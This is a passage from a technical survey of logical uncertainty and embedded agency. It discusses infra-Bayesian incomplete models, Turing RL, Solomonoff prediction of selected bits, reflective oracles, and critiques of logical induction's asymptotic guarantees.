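The proof adapts the method of logical induction, with gamblers in place of traders. A relative of Kakutani's theorem shows that there are forecasts against which each gambler can win only a bounded amount. For each incomplete model, Kosoy adds gamblers whose bets are profitable on average if the model is true and the forecasts stay away from it. The forecasts therefore have to approach the model if it is true. The theorem is about sequences of observations instead of logic, and it gives no rate of convergence. Kosoy sets aside the question of computation.

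### Planning for the worst member

An agent may have to act on the odd-numbered bits, which a forecaster can leave open. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel, as a framework for reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) without realizability. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each plan by its expected reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan, and picks the plan that scores highest.

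Suppose an agent knows the copying rule and, on each bit, can either bet a dollar at even odds or pass. It passes on odd-numbered bits because, whichever value it bets on, some member of the set makes it lose. On even-numbered bits it bets that the previous bit will be repeated, and it wins under every member. It therefore earns a dollar per pair of bits, no matter how the odd-numbered bits are produced.

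Planning for the worst case need not mean being paranoid about unlikely disasters such as a meteor strike. If the hypothesis caps the probability of a strike at one in a million, and a strike would ruin every plan equally, the possibility lowers the value of all plans by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice. It matters only if some easy precaution would help.

The hope is to guarantee that if the true environment belongs to one of the agent's hypotheses, the agent will eventually earn nearly as much as it could in the worst case that hypothesis allows. This cannot hold in every environment, because an early mistake may be irreversible. Kosoy thinks that something like the absence of such traps is enough. For example, the guarantee holds if there are finitely many hypotheses and the agent's life divides into episodes that each start afresh. The general conditions are less clear.

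*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa (the forum names of Appel and Kosoy), lists the grain of truth problem among those infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve. A player would need only a hypothesis that gets some useful feature of the opponent's strategy right, not one that contains the exact strategy. Appel and Kosoy later turned to naturalized induction, and Kosoy discusses that work, called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022).

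### Running programs as a kind of observation

To extend this theory to logical uncertainty, Kosoy proposes connecting the agent to a universal computer. The agent can enter a program, wait, and see the output. Kosoy calls this Turing reinforcement learning, or Turing RL. It lets the agent learn about the outputs of programs by observation, and the agent can have incomplete models of them too. For example, it could run a program that computes the early digits of pi and form a hypothesis about how often 7 appears among later digits.

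A hypothesis can also link programs to the physical world. Suppose the weather follows a short program that takes two days to forecast one day ahead. Because the program is short, the agent can learn from fairly few observations that the weather follows it, but the forecasts arrive too late to be useful. A much longer program gives the same forecasts in an hour. The agent could not learn this longer program from the weather alone in any reasonable time, because it would need a huge number of observations. But in its spare time it can run programs and learn that the two are equivalent, and then use the longer one to forecast the weather.

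Kosoy wants a theorem that bounds two things separately. The number of physical observations the agent needs should depend on how complex the physical hypothesis is, and the amount of experimenting with programs should depend on how complex the mathematical hypothesis is.

In later work on what she calls metacognitive agents, Kosoy gives the agent hypotheses about what every program would output, including combinations of outputs that are mathematically impossible. These hypotheses only have to meet weak consistency conditions, so that learning about them stays feasible. Kosoy argues that they set the right standard for judging the agent. Judging it only by its hypotheses about the physical world would be too weak a standard, because an agent that consults its computer can get more reward. Judging it as if it knew the output of every program would assume logical omniscience again and lead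 back to agents like AIXI.

### Whether belief has to follow Bayes' rule

Kosoy and Demski have argued about which approach is more basic. Kosoy asks why an agent should care whether imaginary traders could exploit its beliefs if nobody in its environment can make those trades. In her view, beliefs serve action, so they should be judged by how well they help an agent get what it wants.

Demski accepts this as a weakness of the trading argument and would like a formal link to practical success. But Demski thinks the approach deserves some credit because it keeps implying properties that people find attractive for other reasons. The list of demands that logical inductors meet is the best evidence for this. It is less clear how well Turing RL would meet such demands, because much of Turing RL consists of definitions and of guarantees that Kosoy hopes to prove.

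Demski's position is radical probabilism, the view that rational belief change need not follow Bayes' rule. People sometimes sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer opinion, though they can't name anything they learned overnight. A strict Bayesian must either attribute the change to hidden evidence or call it irrational. A radical probabilist thinks it can be rational without such evidence, provided that the person's beliefs over time meet certain constraints, such as not expecting their opinion to move in a known direction. Logical inductors are consistent with this view because the logical induction criterion does not prescribe how a price must change from one day to the next.

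Kosoy replies that Turing RL already allows for this, because a radical change of belief is equivalent to a Bayesian update on evidence that an observer cannot see. In Turing RL, seeing the output of a program can change the agent's beliefs about the physical world without any new physical observation.

Demski agrees that one can describe the change this way, but still wants a theory of which changes are rational that doesn't require specifying the hidden evidence first. A Turing RL agent could imitate such a reasoner by watching a program that reasons that way, but Demski suspects this might take far more computation than reasoning that way directly.

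Kosoy and Demski also disagree about whether a theory of belief has to describe logical reasoning at all. Infra-Bayesianism does not require an agent to be certain of tautologies, even those with short proofs. When Kosoy asked for a case in which an agent would do badly as a result, Demski had none and did not claim that one exists. Demski objected that a learning algorithm may learn to handle logical puzzles well by discarding whatever fails, and this would not explain what the correct reasoning is.

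Demski suspected that a broader theory contains both logical induction and incomplete models. An incomplete model that allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 resembles a dealer who buys a share at 40 cents and sells it at 60, whereas a logical inductor trades at a single price. A market with separate buying and selling prices might combine the two approaches, but Demski did not know how to formalize it.

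### Whether universal induction already suffices

The copying rule, under which each even-numbered bit repeats the one before, was a test case in universal induction long before Kosoy used it. A child soon notices the pattern, but Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply if the odd-numbered bits don't come from a computable source. Hutter asked whether Solomonoff's predictor would still learn the rule. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) answered the question after experts had failed to for six years.

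The answer depends on the fact that some programs in Solomonoff's mixture print a few bits and then stop or loop forever, a detail that hardly matters elsewhere in the theory. Because of these programs, the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 as the next bit add up to less than 1, and the rest is in effect the probability that the stream ends. Solomonoff also defined a normalized version, which rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1.

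Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized predictor learns rules that may predict only some of the bits in a stream. Such a rule is a program that looks at the bits so far and either predicts the next bit or declines to. If the program always reaches a decision, makes infinitely many predictions, and is never wrong about the stream, then the normalized predictor's probability for the right bit converges to 1 at the places where the program makes a prediction. The other bits can be anything. In handwriting recognition, for example, a learner sees an image, guesses which letter it shows, and then sees the answer. The label may follow from the image by a simple rule even if no simple process generates the images.

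The unnormalized predictor can fail even on the copying rule. The proof builds a stream by repeatedly choosing bits to which the predictor assigns low probability. The programs that keep printing bits lose more and more of their weight, until at times the predictor assigns a probability close to 1 to the stream being about to end. Repeating each bit of this stream gives a new stream that obeys the copying rule, but the predictor's probability for the correct even-numbered bit does not converge to 1.

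This failure is milder than it sounds. The normalized predictor does converge on the same stream, so the unnormalized one must eventually give the right bit far more probability than the wrong one. The missing probability goes to the possibility that the stream ends. The normalized version's forecasts are also no harder to compute, because in both cases a program can only approach the forecasts in the limit.

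The theorem requires a rule that always reaches a decision, which is an obstacle to replacing logical induction with a normalized predictor. The replacement would involve listing the sentences of arithmetic in order, writing 1 for each provable sentence and 0 for the others, and leaving the predictor to find the regularities. The natural rule for mathematics is to search for a proof and predict 1 if one turns up, but for an unprovable sentence the search may never end. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules like this. They also left open whether it extends to rules that give probabilities, and how fast the predictor learns.

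The theorem is also limited to predictions of the next bit when all the earlier ones are known. If two bits far ahead must be equal, the theorem does not imply that the predictor will give them equal probabilities now. A logical inductor does learn relations between pairs of sentences before either sentence has been proved, as long as an efficient program can list the pairs.

### Correcting the predictor's own forecasts

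A mixture of hypotheses learns a partial rule only if it contains the right hypotheses. Suppose the odd-numbered bits look random and each even-numbered bit copies the one before. Hypothesis A models the odd bits as fair coin flips and applies the copying rule. Hypothesis B correctly predicts every odd bit with certainty and also applies the copying rule, except that at every fourth copy it gives the right bit a probability of only 1/10. Over four pairs of bits, A gives the actual data a probability of 1/16 and B gives it 1/10. A mixture of A and B therefore shifts its weight toward B and keeps repeating B's error forever.

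Hypothesis C is B with the mistake corrected. If we add C to the class, it soon outweighs B because it gives the actual data a probability of 1. A class that contains a corrected version of each of its members therefore avoids this problem.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies this idea to a predictor itself. The predictor's hypotheses are all the machines that can consult a fixed reflective oracle, which completes the output distributions of machines that sometimes fail to halt. Wyeth and colleagues had shown that this class contains a Solomonoff-style predictor for the class. Solomonoff's original predictor falls outside its own hypothesis class because its forecasts are in general only limit-computable, so no program can compute them and then correct them.

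Kusum considers rules that set a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1, where a program can compute both limits from the bits so far. The copying rule is an example. Its limits are 0 and 1 before each odd-numbered bit, and both equal the previous bit before each even-numbered one. If the data come from a distribution that stays within the limits, the predictor's forecasts converge to the permitted intervals with probability 1, even if the distribution is not computable.

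Kusum also bounds the total error, measured by squaring the amount by which each forecast falls outside its interval and summing over the infinite sequence. The expected total is at most about 0.35 times the number of bits needed to describe the limits, plus a constant that is the same for every rule, so simpler rules have a smaller bound.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself:

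1. Define a hypothesis that makes the predictor's own forecasts but moves any forecast outside the interval to the nearest limit. If the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the predictor's forecast is 0.9, the corrected forecast is 0.6.
2. A machine with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts and correct them, so this hypothesis is in the class.
3. The predictor gives every hypothesis in the class some weight. On any sequence, its total surprise can therefore exceed the corrected hypothesis's by only a fixed number of bits, which depends on how long it takes to describe the limits.
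4. If the true probability lies in the interval, the corrected forecast does better on average whenever the two differ. With forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6, the average gain is at least 0.45 bits. If the fixed number in step 3 is 1,000 bits, the predictor can make a forecast this bad only about 2,200 times on average, however long the sequence runs.

Rules that give exact probabilities are a special case, in which the two limits coincide. This answers one of Lattimore and colleagues' open questions for the reflective predictor, though Kusum notes that it remains open for the ordinary one. The same method shows that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If forecasts in a given range are weighted, with less weight near its edges, and the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average gap between forecasts and outcomes converges to zero. The general theorem for logical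 inductors guarantees only that this gap keeps returning close to zero. But Kusum's predictor receives each outcome before making its next forecast, while a logical inductor may have to wait a very long time for a proof.

That difference limits what Kusum's theorem can do for logical uncertainty. An extension covers claims about the next m bits, such as "the next two bits will be equal", so the predictor can learn some relations before it sees either bit. But m must stay fixed, and the error bound grows with m. The theorem needs a reflective oracle, which is at best limit-computable. It also requires rules whose limits a program can always compute, which excludes a proof search that may never end.

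### What remains of the argument for incomplete models

Kusum's result undermines one argument for incomplete models, which is that a Bayesian mixture cannot be relied on to learn a partial pattern in a world it can't otherwise describe. A mixture can learn such a pattern if its class of hypotheses is closed under corrections to the mixture's forecasts. For computable limits on the next bit, Kusum improves on Kosoy's theorem by giving a particular predictor and a bound on its total error. Kosoy's theorem still covers many more kinds of incomplete model, and it applies to any countable list of them, with no closure condition.

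The argument from action also still holds. Suppose the earlier agent, which may bet a dollar at even odds on each bit, uses the reflective predictor's forecasts to maximize expected reward. An adversary who knows the forecasts sets each odd-numbered bit to the value the predictor considers less likely. The forecasts for these bits converge to one half, which is as good as any forecaster could do. But whenever a forecast is even slightly above or below one half, a bet looks favourable, so the agent bets and loses. Its losses on the odd-numbered bits roughly cancel its winnings on the even-numbered ones. The infra-Bayesian agent still wins a dollar per pair of bits because it doesn't bet on the odd-numbered ones.

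Both agents have learned the copying rule and neither can predict the odd-numbered bits, but they act differently on that uncertainty. An adversary who can read an agent's forecasts is an extreme case, but an embedded agent may well meet other agents that can predict its behavior.

### Estimates from arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, has pursued another approach to mathematical uncertainty. In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and arguments about it, which need not be proofs, and returns a best guess. By default, the estimator treats two things as independent until an argument shows how they are connected.

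Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one n in (ln N)². But a large prime n is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on bring the factor down from 2 to about 1.32, and the resulting estimate agrees well with actual counts.

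A logical inductor would arrive at such a figure because traders who bet that way had made money on similar questions. A heuristic estimator would have to derive it from the arguments, so someone could see which argument produced the estimate and what would change it. This could help with a single conjecture that resembles nothing else, where a logical inductor's guarantees are weakest. But Christiano, Neyman and Xu only listed the properties they wanted and had no general algorithm that met them, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their algorithm met their criterion.

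### Permission to be ignorant

Philosophers have tried to relax the Bayesian rules just enough that ordinary ignorance of logic no longer counts as irrational. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the example of a student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and is asked whether a complicated formula is a tautology. The student is surely not irrational to be unsure at first and to become more confident as each row comes out true.

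Pettigrew builds on Hacking's 1967 proposal to apply the Dutch book argument to personally possible worlds. A world is personally possible for someone if nothing they have seen, worked out or otherwise learned has ruled it out, even if it is logically impossible. On this view, a person's beliefs are irrational only if they would lead the person to accept bets that together lose money in every personally possible world.

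For example, suppose someone has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, and C is in fact "A or B". Before they notice this, all eight combinations of true and false seem possible to them, and any probabilities they assign to the three sentences are rational. Once they notice it, four combinations remain. C must now be at least as probable as A and as B, and its probability can't exceed the sum of theirs. If they then learn that A and B cannot both be true, three combinations remain, and the probability of C must equal that sum.

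Pettigrew also explains how to update. A person's probabilities have to be a weighted average over the worlds that are possible for them, and when they rule out some of these worlds, they should keep the relative weights of the rest. Suppose someone who knows that C means "A or B" has probabilities of 1/4 for A, 2/3 for B and 3/4 for C, and gives a weight of 1/6 to the world where A and B are both true. If they learn that this world is impossible, their probabilities become 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. They don't need to have had a prior opinion about the sentence "A and B are not both true". Kosoy's reply to Demski about unseen evidence relies on the same idea.

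Pettigrew does not discuss logical induction, but his personally possible worlds resemble the plausible worlds in which Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares. His rule is stricter than theirs in one respect, because it applies every day and not just in the long run. But it gives much less guidance about what to believe before a proof arrives. It lets someone who knows only that the 10^100th digit of pi is one of the ten digits give 7 a probability of 0.99, as long as the ten probabilities add up to 1. His update rule is a form of Bayesian updating, so a reasoner who applied it to arithmetic with the kind of computable prior that Demski considered would be open to trolling.

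Pettigrew is more helpful on when to think. He uses I. J. Good's theorem that a person should expect free information to make their decisions better, or at least no worse. Suppose someone is 50% sure of a formula, and using it gains $10 if it is right and loses $10 if it is wrong. Without checking, their expected gain is zero. If they check first, they will use the formula only if it is right, for an expected gain of $5, so rationality requires them to check if the effort costs less than $5. This explains why it can be irrational to miss a simple tautology but not to miss a complicated one. It also explains why an ideal agent, for whom reasoning is free, should be logically omniscient.

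A logical inductor has no test like Pettigrew's for deciding which questions are worth its computation. But Pettigrew's test requires the expected value of a calculation that a person has not yet done, and his rules allow almost any opinion about how that calculation will turn out.

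## Whether guarantees that hold only in the limit are enough

Someone deciding whether a question needs more thought has to judge how reliable their present answer is. The theorems about logical induction and reflective oracles give little help with this, because they mostly describe where beliefs or strategies end up, but not when they get there. Since 2017, critics have argued that we can learn nothing from such guarantees about a reasoner that has to stop and act.

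### Any beliefs for any finite time

A logical inductor can have absurd prices on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor.

Suppose a trader exploits the altered market. A second trader can store a table of the altered prices for the affected days and use it to make exactly the same trades in the original market. It pays different amounts on those days, but the total difference is a fixed sum, so its gains are still unbounded and it exploits the original market.

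We could take a logical inductor and replace its beliefs for the first 10^100 days with anything, such as near-certainty that every digit of pi is a 9, and it would still be a logical inductor. So nobody can find out whether a reasoner is a logical inductor by watching it, however long they watch, and someone who knows that it is one can infer nothing from that about its beliefs on any particular day.

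The algorithm is more definite than the criterion because it computes its prices from a list of traders, but the proof that it works holds for any order of the list. Trader number k starts on day k, so if someone put a trillion useless strategies first, no useful trader would start for a trillion days.

### Each pattern on its own schedule

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns patterns "in a timely manner", which they define as follows. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be an efficiently listed sequence of sentences, and let p_n be the right probability for φ_n. For every ε > 0, there must be a day N such that on every later day n, the price of φ_n is within ε of p_n. The learning is "timely" because after day N the reasoner prices φ_n accurately on day n, which may be long before φ_n is proved. But the definition puts no limit on N, so the reasoner may take an enormous time to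 reach this accuracy.

The day N also varies from pattern to pattern. Suppose a reasoner masters pattern k on day 10^k. It masters every pattern eventually, but by day one million it has mastered only six of infinitely many. This is pointwise convergence. Uniform convergence would require a single day after which the reasoner is within ε on every pattern.

No reasoner could meet that standard. Suppose that in one pattern every sentence is true, and in another the first million are true and the rest are false. A reasoner that learns from results cannot tell the two apart during the first million sentences. Some traders will also always contain information that the market prices don't reflect. A block of three far-off digits of pi has a thousand possible values, so a sensible price for each is a tenth of a cent. A trader whose program happens to contain the right value can turn one dollar into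 a thousand, even though the reasoner made no mistake in setting that price.

A more troubling fact is that no program can work out the schedule in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by contradiction:

1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence φ and any margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem.
2. To find out whether φ is a theorem, start looking for a proof. At the same time, try smaller and smaller margins, and look for a day after the calculated one on which the price is 1 − ε or less.
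3. If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds. If it is not, its price converges to something below 1, so the search for a low price succeeds.
4. One of the searches always ends, so this method decides whether any given sentence is a theorem. No program can do that.

The same result holds for patterns, because one theorem repeated every day is also an efficient sequence of theorems. Any computable reasoner that avoids unfounded certainty has the same limitation, because the proof assumes only that a program can compute each day's prices and that sentences without a proof never approach certainty.

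### What the algorithm costs

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm. They call the running time underspecified because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. Two steps clearly take a lot of computation. To enforce budgets and check prices, the algorithm goes through the possible combinations of true and false for the sentences it is trading. Twenty sentences have about a million combinations, and 300 have more than 10^90. The algorithm also finds the prices by trying one list of rational numbers after another.

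No logical inductor can compute its prices for day n in time polynomial in n. If one could, an efficient trader could run the same computation and know the prices before trading. It could then switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50, which is enough to exploit the inductor's prices for the self-referential sentence χ. The continuity rule prevents such switches only when a trader responds to the prices it is given, not when it has computed them itself.

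Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how much computing time an inductor uses each day and how many days it needs to converge. They leave the size of this trade-off as an open problem.

The criterion sets only a minimum for an inductor's power, so two inductors that receive the same theorems can differ greatly in accuracy on the same day. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* describes two logical inductors for arithmetic, one of which combines much slower and more powerful traders than the criterion requires. It still qualifies, because its traders include all the efficient ones. If it can compute the truth of certain sentences to which the weaker inductor can only give a probability of one half, the average of their prices is about 0.75 for the true sentences and 0.25 for the false ones. An efficient trader can use these averages to tell which sentences are true,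 and profit by trading on them, so the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor.

### The criticisms of 2017

In 2017, a critic posting on a research forum as IAFF User 240 argued that the logical induction criterion is too weak to pick out good reasoners, and that the framework "just isn't built for uniform convergence". Each trader who can profit reveals a flaw in the reasoner's beliefs, and the theorems show that every such flaw is eventually corrected. But on any given day, nobody can tell whether the algorithm has reached the trader who would exploit a particular flaw.

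The critic distinguished the algorithm's method for combining many strategies into a single set of prices from its trick of working through an infinite list of traders. The theorems about all efficient traders depend on the trick. If the algorithm were changed to stop adding traders after some number too large for any computer to reach, the theorems would all fail, but nobody would ever see a different price. The critic concluded that the theorems give no reason to expect good prices.

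Structural risk minimization, a method from statistics, illustrates what the critic found missing. It also chooses from a potentially infinite list of model classes, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. But it takes them in order of flexibility, and the bound on its error depends on that order. Another order would work just as well in the limit but much worse on a real data set.

Kosoy agreed that logical induction was not a practical algorithm, but replied that it was meant as an existence proof, to show that a reasoner could have certain properties. Kosoy compared it to the machine learning theorem that, under certain conditions, choosing the hypothesis that best fits the data gives good predictions once there is enough data. For neural networks, finding the best fit is computationally intractable in general, so engineers improve the network in small steps instead, and this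 works. Kosoy also suggested listing traders by the length of their programs, so that simple patterns come first, as in Solomonoff induction.

Kosoy's most specific reply was that the proof gives a stronger guarantee than the criterion states. In online learning, where a program predicts repeatedly and sees each result, the standard theorems limit how many mistakes the program makes but not when it makes them. A similar bound holds for logical induction if one tracks the finite amounts in the proof.

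For Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, the calculation is short. The trading firm never gains more than $1, and all its other traders together never lose it more than $2. The copy of trader k with budget b makes up a fraction 2^(−k−b) of the firm, so it can never gain more than

3 · 2^(k+b) dollars.

Suppose trader number 10 repeatedly looks through a sequence of theorems for one priced at 90 cents or less, buys a share, and waits for the proof. With a budget of $2, it can gain at most 3 · 2^12 dollars, or $12,288. It makes at least 10 cents on each theorem, so it can find at most 122,880 such bargains, however long the market runs. If it instead starts with $1 and stakes all its money each time, its money grows by at least a ninth with each proof, and the maximum number of bargains falls to 89. Moving the trader one place further down the list raises that maximum by six or seven.

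This bound answers part of the criticism, but it depends on the order in which the traders are listed. A trader that takes 20 bits to describe might be a million places down the list, where the bound is nearly seven million bargains. If the algorithm weighted traders by description length, as Kosoy suggested, the bound would be about 155.

The other weakness is delay. In ordinary online learning, the result arrives soon after the prediction, but a trader in theorems has to wait for a proof, and the bound excludes any bad prices that appear while the trader's money is tied up. If each proof takes a thousand times as long as the last, even 89 bargains could be spread over more time than any reasoner will have.

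Another participant thought logical induction was worse off than most asymptotic results. An exponential-time algorithm gives little hope of a practical one if no fast algorithm can exist. For logical induction, the wait for good beliefs is uncomputable as well as long. The theorems about good beliefs before a proof arrives have the same problem, because they also guarantee only that the beliefs will eventually be good.

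The critic was right that meeting the criterion guarantees nothing by any particular date. But the mistake bound shows that the algorithm has a property that matters at finite times, and that the order of its traders affects how useful that property is. The critic accepted that the method of combining traders might lead to good practical algorithms, but did not think the theorems made this more likely.

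### One deductive process or all of them

Appel, writing as Diffractor, raised the opposite worry, that the criterion is too strong. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that a reasoner whose prices never change cannot meet it. The limiting beliefs of a logical inductor are a fixed set of prices, so a reasoner that held them from the start would fail the criterion, even though the inductor that approaches them meets it.

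Suppose the deductive process reveals one bit each day, every bit is 0, and the reasoner is certain of this from the beginning. It therefore sells shares in "the next bit is 1" for nothing. Each day, a trader takes more of these free shares than the day before. The shares always turn out to be worthless, but on the day the trader takes them, they still have value in some plausible world. The trader risks nothing, and its net worth in the most favourable plausible world grows without limit, so it counts as exploiting the reasoner, even though the reasoner is never wrong.

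Appel's proof also covers prices above zero, using bits that the axioms never settle. Any string of such bits can continue with a 0 or a 1, and a share in one of these continuations costs at most half as much as a share in the string. A trader who keeps following the cheaper continuation and buys a share in each longer string spends a bounded total, but every share pays out in the world where the strings are true. Unlike a reasoner with fixed prices, a logical inductor can raise its prices as the trader buys. Appel concluded that the criterion seemed to restrict "the dance of the traders as they approach the limit" more than the limit itself.

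One researcher replied that Garrabrant and colleagues should have stated the criterion for all deductive processes instead of one. A universal inductor would turn any history of proved theorems into prices and meet the criterion whichever process supplied the theorems. The researcher also described a weaker criterion that allows constant beliefs. More reasoners meet this criterion for a single process, including some designed with the answers already built in. But the researcher recalled a proof, which they credited mostly to Sam Eisenstat, that any method meeting the weaker criterion for every process also meets the original. Neither of them had published the proof, and the researcher warned that it might need further technical assumptions.

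The universal version is a better definition of learning, because a reasoner that started with the answers has not learned anything. Adopting it would not require a new algorithm, since the existing one already works with whatever theorems it receives. However, the universal version still sets no deadlines, so an inductor that satisfies it could have absurd beliefs for the first 10^100 days, whatever the deductive process.

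### Whether the criterion asks too much

In 2026, a researcher in MATS, an AI safety research training programme, argued that the criterion is overkill. A logical inductor must not be exploitable by any efficient trader, so the algorithm eventually has to run all of them. It can't drop a trader that looks unpromising, because even a trader with a tiny weight would give the combination of all traders unbounded gains if its own gains were unbounded. People with limited time have to decide what to ignore, and the criterion doesn't allow this. The researcher also thought such an exhaustive method would be hard to approximate.

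The researcher's main example was the sequence of sentences "the nth binary digit of pi is 1". Because the digits look random, a sensible reasoner should give each sentence a probability of one half until it computes the digit. But for large enough n, a logical inductor has to be nearly certain of the nth digit by day n. The researcher considered this an absurdly high standard.

The example does not show that the standard is absurd. Programs can compute the first n digits of pi in time polynomial in n, and a logical inductor spends more time than that computing its prices for day n. A reasoner that gave the digit a probability of one half would be skipping an easy calculation it had time to do.

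For much more distant digits, a logical inductor behaves as the researcher wanted. No known method finds digit number 2^n in time polynomial in n. If these digits are as unpredictable as they look, its prices converge to one half, by the same theorem that gives one tenth for distant decimal digits.

A different version of the example makes a better case for guarantees without deadlines. Polynomial time includes very large powers of n, so a program that computes digit number n^100 on day n counts as efficient. On day 10, that is digit number 10^100. A logical inductor must eventually know digit number n^100 by day n, which no real reasoner could do. The criterion can require this only because it doesn't set a day by which the inductor must start doing so.

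Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method would also work with traders limited to linear time instead of polynomial time, though the resulting market would have weaker properties. The MATS researcher suggested limiting the criterion to simple traders and listing them in order of complexity, but had not found a version that seemed principled.

### An oracle that may still change its answer

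The limit is a more basic problem for reflective oracles. Leike and colleagues' search through drafts converges on one, but it tests draft number k by running machines for only k steps. Suppose a machine runs for 10^100 steps and then outputs 1. Until k reaches 10^100, the draft can wrongly answer that this machine does not output 1. The search then has to change that answer and any others that depend on it.

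No program can calculate how long a limit-computable reflective oracle will take to converge. If one could, it could also estimate, to within 0.1, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any query. A version of the machine D could then use this estimate in place of the oracle's answer about itself, and output the opposite. If the machine outputs 1, the oracle must always answer 1, so the estimate is at least 0.9 and the machine outputs 0. Assuming that it outputs 0 leads to a contradiction in the same way. The same argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable.

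A logical inductor's prices on a given day may be poor, but a finite computation produces them, so the reasoner can use them. In Leike and colleagues' theorem, each move depends on the limit of an endless computation, and the players approach best responses only over endless play. The theorem no longer applies if a finite-stage approximation replaces the oracle.

This matters less for a single finite game, which involves only a few queries about machines that soon stop. A program can search for answers that are nearly consistent with one another, just as it can search for an approximate Nash equilibrium. The problem arises when the players' hypotheses include every machine that can consult the oracle.

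### Reasoners of equal power

An agent with a reflective oracle can learn in one step whether the 10^100th digit of pi is 7. It describes a machine that computes the digit and outputs 1 if it is 7 and 0 if it is not. This machine always stops, so the oracle has to answer correctly. The agent is logically omniscient about every sentence that the axioms prove or refute, because it can use the same method with a machine that searches for a proof of the sentence or of its negation.

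It can learn the probabilities of another agent's moves in the same way, with a few queries, however long that agent's program would take to choose a move. Wyeth (2025, *Unbounded Embedded Agency*) considers reflective oracles a reasonable model for agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence.

The reflective-oracle model does not fit a small agent that has to predict a larger one. A chess novice can't work out a grandmaster's next move but can still expect to lose. With a reflective oracle, the novice could look up the probability of each move. The theory does not describe a real novice's vaguer but still useful beliefs.

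An agent can face this problem even when it reasons about itself. Suppose it tests about 2^ℓ programs as hypotheses and runs each for t steps, for a total of about 2^ℓ · t steps. A hypothesis that describes the agent then has t steps to predict a computation about 2^ℓ times as long, or about a million times as long if ℓ is 20. The agent needs reasonable beliefs about a computation that it cannot run in the time available. Logical induction is designed to provide such beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be reasonable by any particular time.

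### Whether an ideal has to run

The usual defence of both results is that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can run it. This is clearly right for some purposes. The logical induction algorithm, however slow, proves that a computable reasoner can meet twelve old requirements at once. Some researchers also expect practical systems to come close enough to meeting the logical induction criterion to share many of the properties of logical inductors. But a sceptic compared ignoring how much computation a method needs to designing a vehicle while ignoring drag.

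Shannon's idealized chess player, which Soares and Fallenstein cite as a precedent, offers only limited support. Shannon's search is finite, and one can calculate an upper bound on its running time in advance. A program that looks a few moves ahead also searches part of the same tree. By contrast, no general method can calculate how far a logical inductor's price for a sentence is from its limit, and an early approximation of a reflective oracle may share few answers with the final oracle.

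Wyeth also works with idealized agents, but doubts that anyone will soon find a satisfactory theory of computational uncertainty (uncertainty about the results of computations). A complete theory of reasoning with limited resources would be something like the best possible program for a given physical machine, and even an approximate one would seem to solve AI in practice. Developing a theory that assigns probabilities to the results of computations seems to require working through much of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. According to Wyeth, the best current proposals outperform every polynomial-time method but take exponential time themselves. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism seems more promising to Wyeth.

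Wyeth therefore studies agents that are part of their world but have unlimited computing power. This risks becoming a "theory of nothing", because any agent inside a computationally limited universe must be limited too. Gradually increasing the computing power of both the agent and its environment might not solve this, since the result could depend on which grows faster.

Some problems of embedded agency have little to do with computing power. Wyeth gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in one room can corrupt its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering the room, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions from experience could learn that it misbehaves there, however much computing power it had.

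This defence of idealization works better for reflective oracles than for logical induction. Players who model each other would face a circular problem even with unlimited computation, and reflective oracles solve that problem. Logical uncertainty exists only because reasoners lack the time to work everything out, so a theory of it should describe what a reasoner can achieve in a given amount of time. Logical induction hardly does this. But Wyeth's doubt is a prediction about future research, and no one has proved that a better theory is impossible.

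For logical induction, a theorem about rates could settle the dispute. It would specify an algorithm, its running time and a limited class of traders, such as those with programs of at most ℓ bits that run in at most n² steps on day n. It would then bound the algorithm's total error against those traders by day n, allowing for the delay before proofs arrive. The limit of 89 bargains is a bound of this general kind, but it ignores running time and delay. If the new bound were small for realistic values of ℓ and n, the critics' main objection would fail. A proof that every algorithm with such a bound is too slow to run would show they were right.

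Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest an experiment in which researchers would choose a narrow field and a set of very fast traders, use standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices, and see whether the prices come to follow logical patterns. Success would show that the method of combining traders is useful, but not that the theorems about the limit explain why.

For reflective oracles, the corresponding theorem would cover players with different, finite amounts of computing power. It would have to show how many rounds they need to come within ε of an equilibrium and how the weakest player can assign sensible probabilities to the moves of opponents it cannot simulate.

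## Choosing actions with a logical inductor

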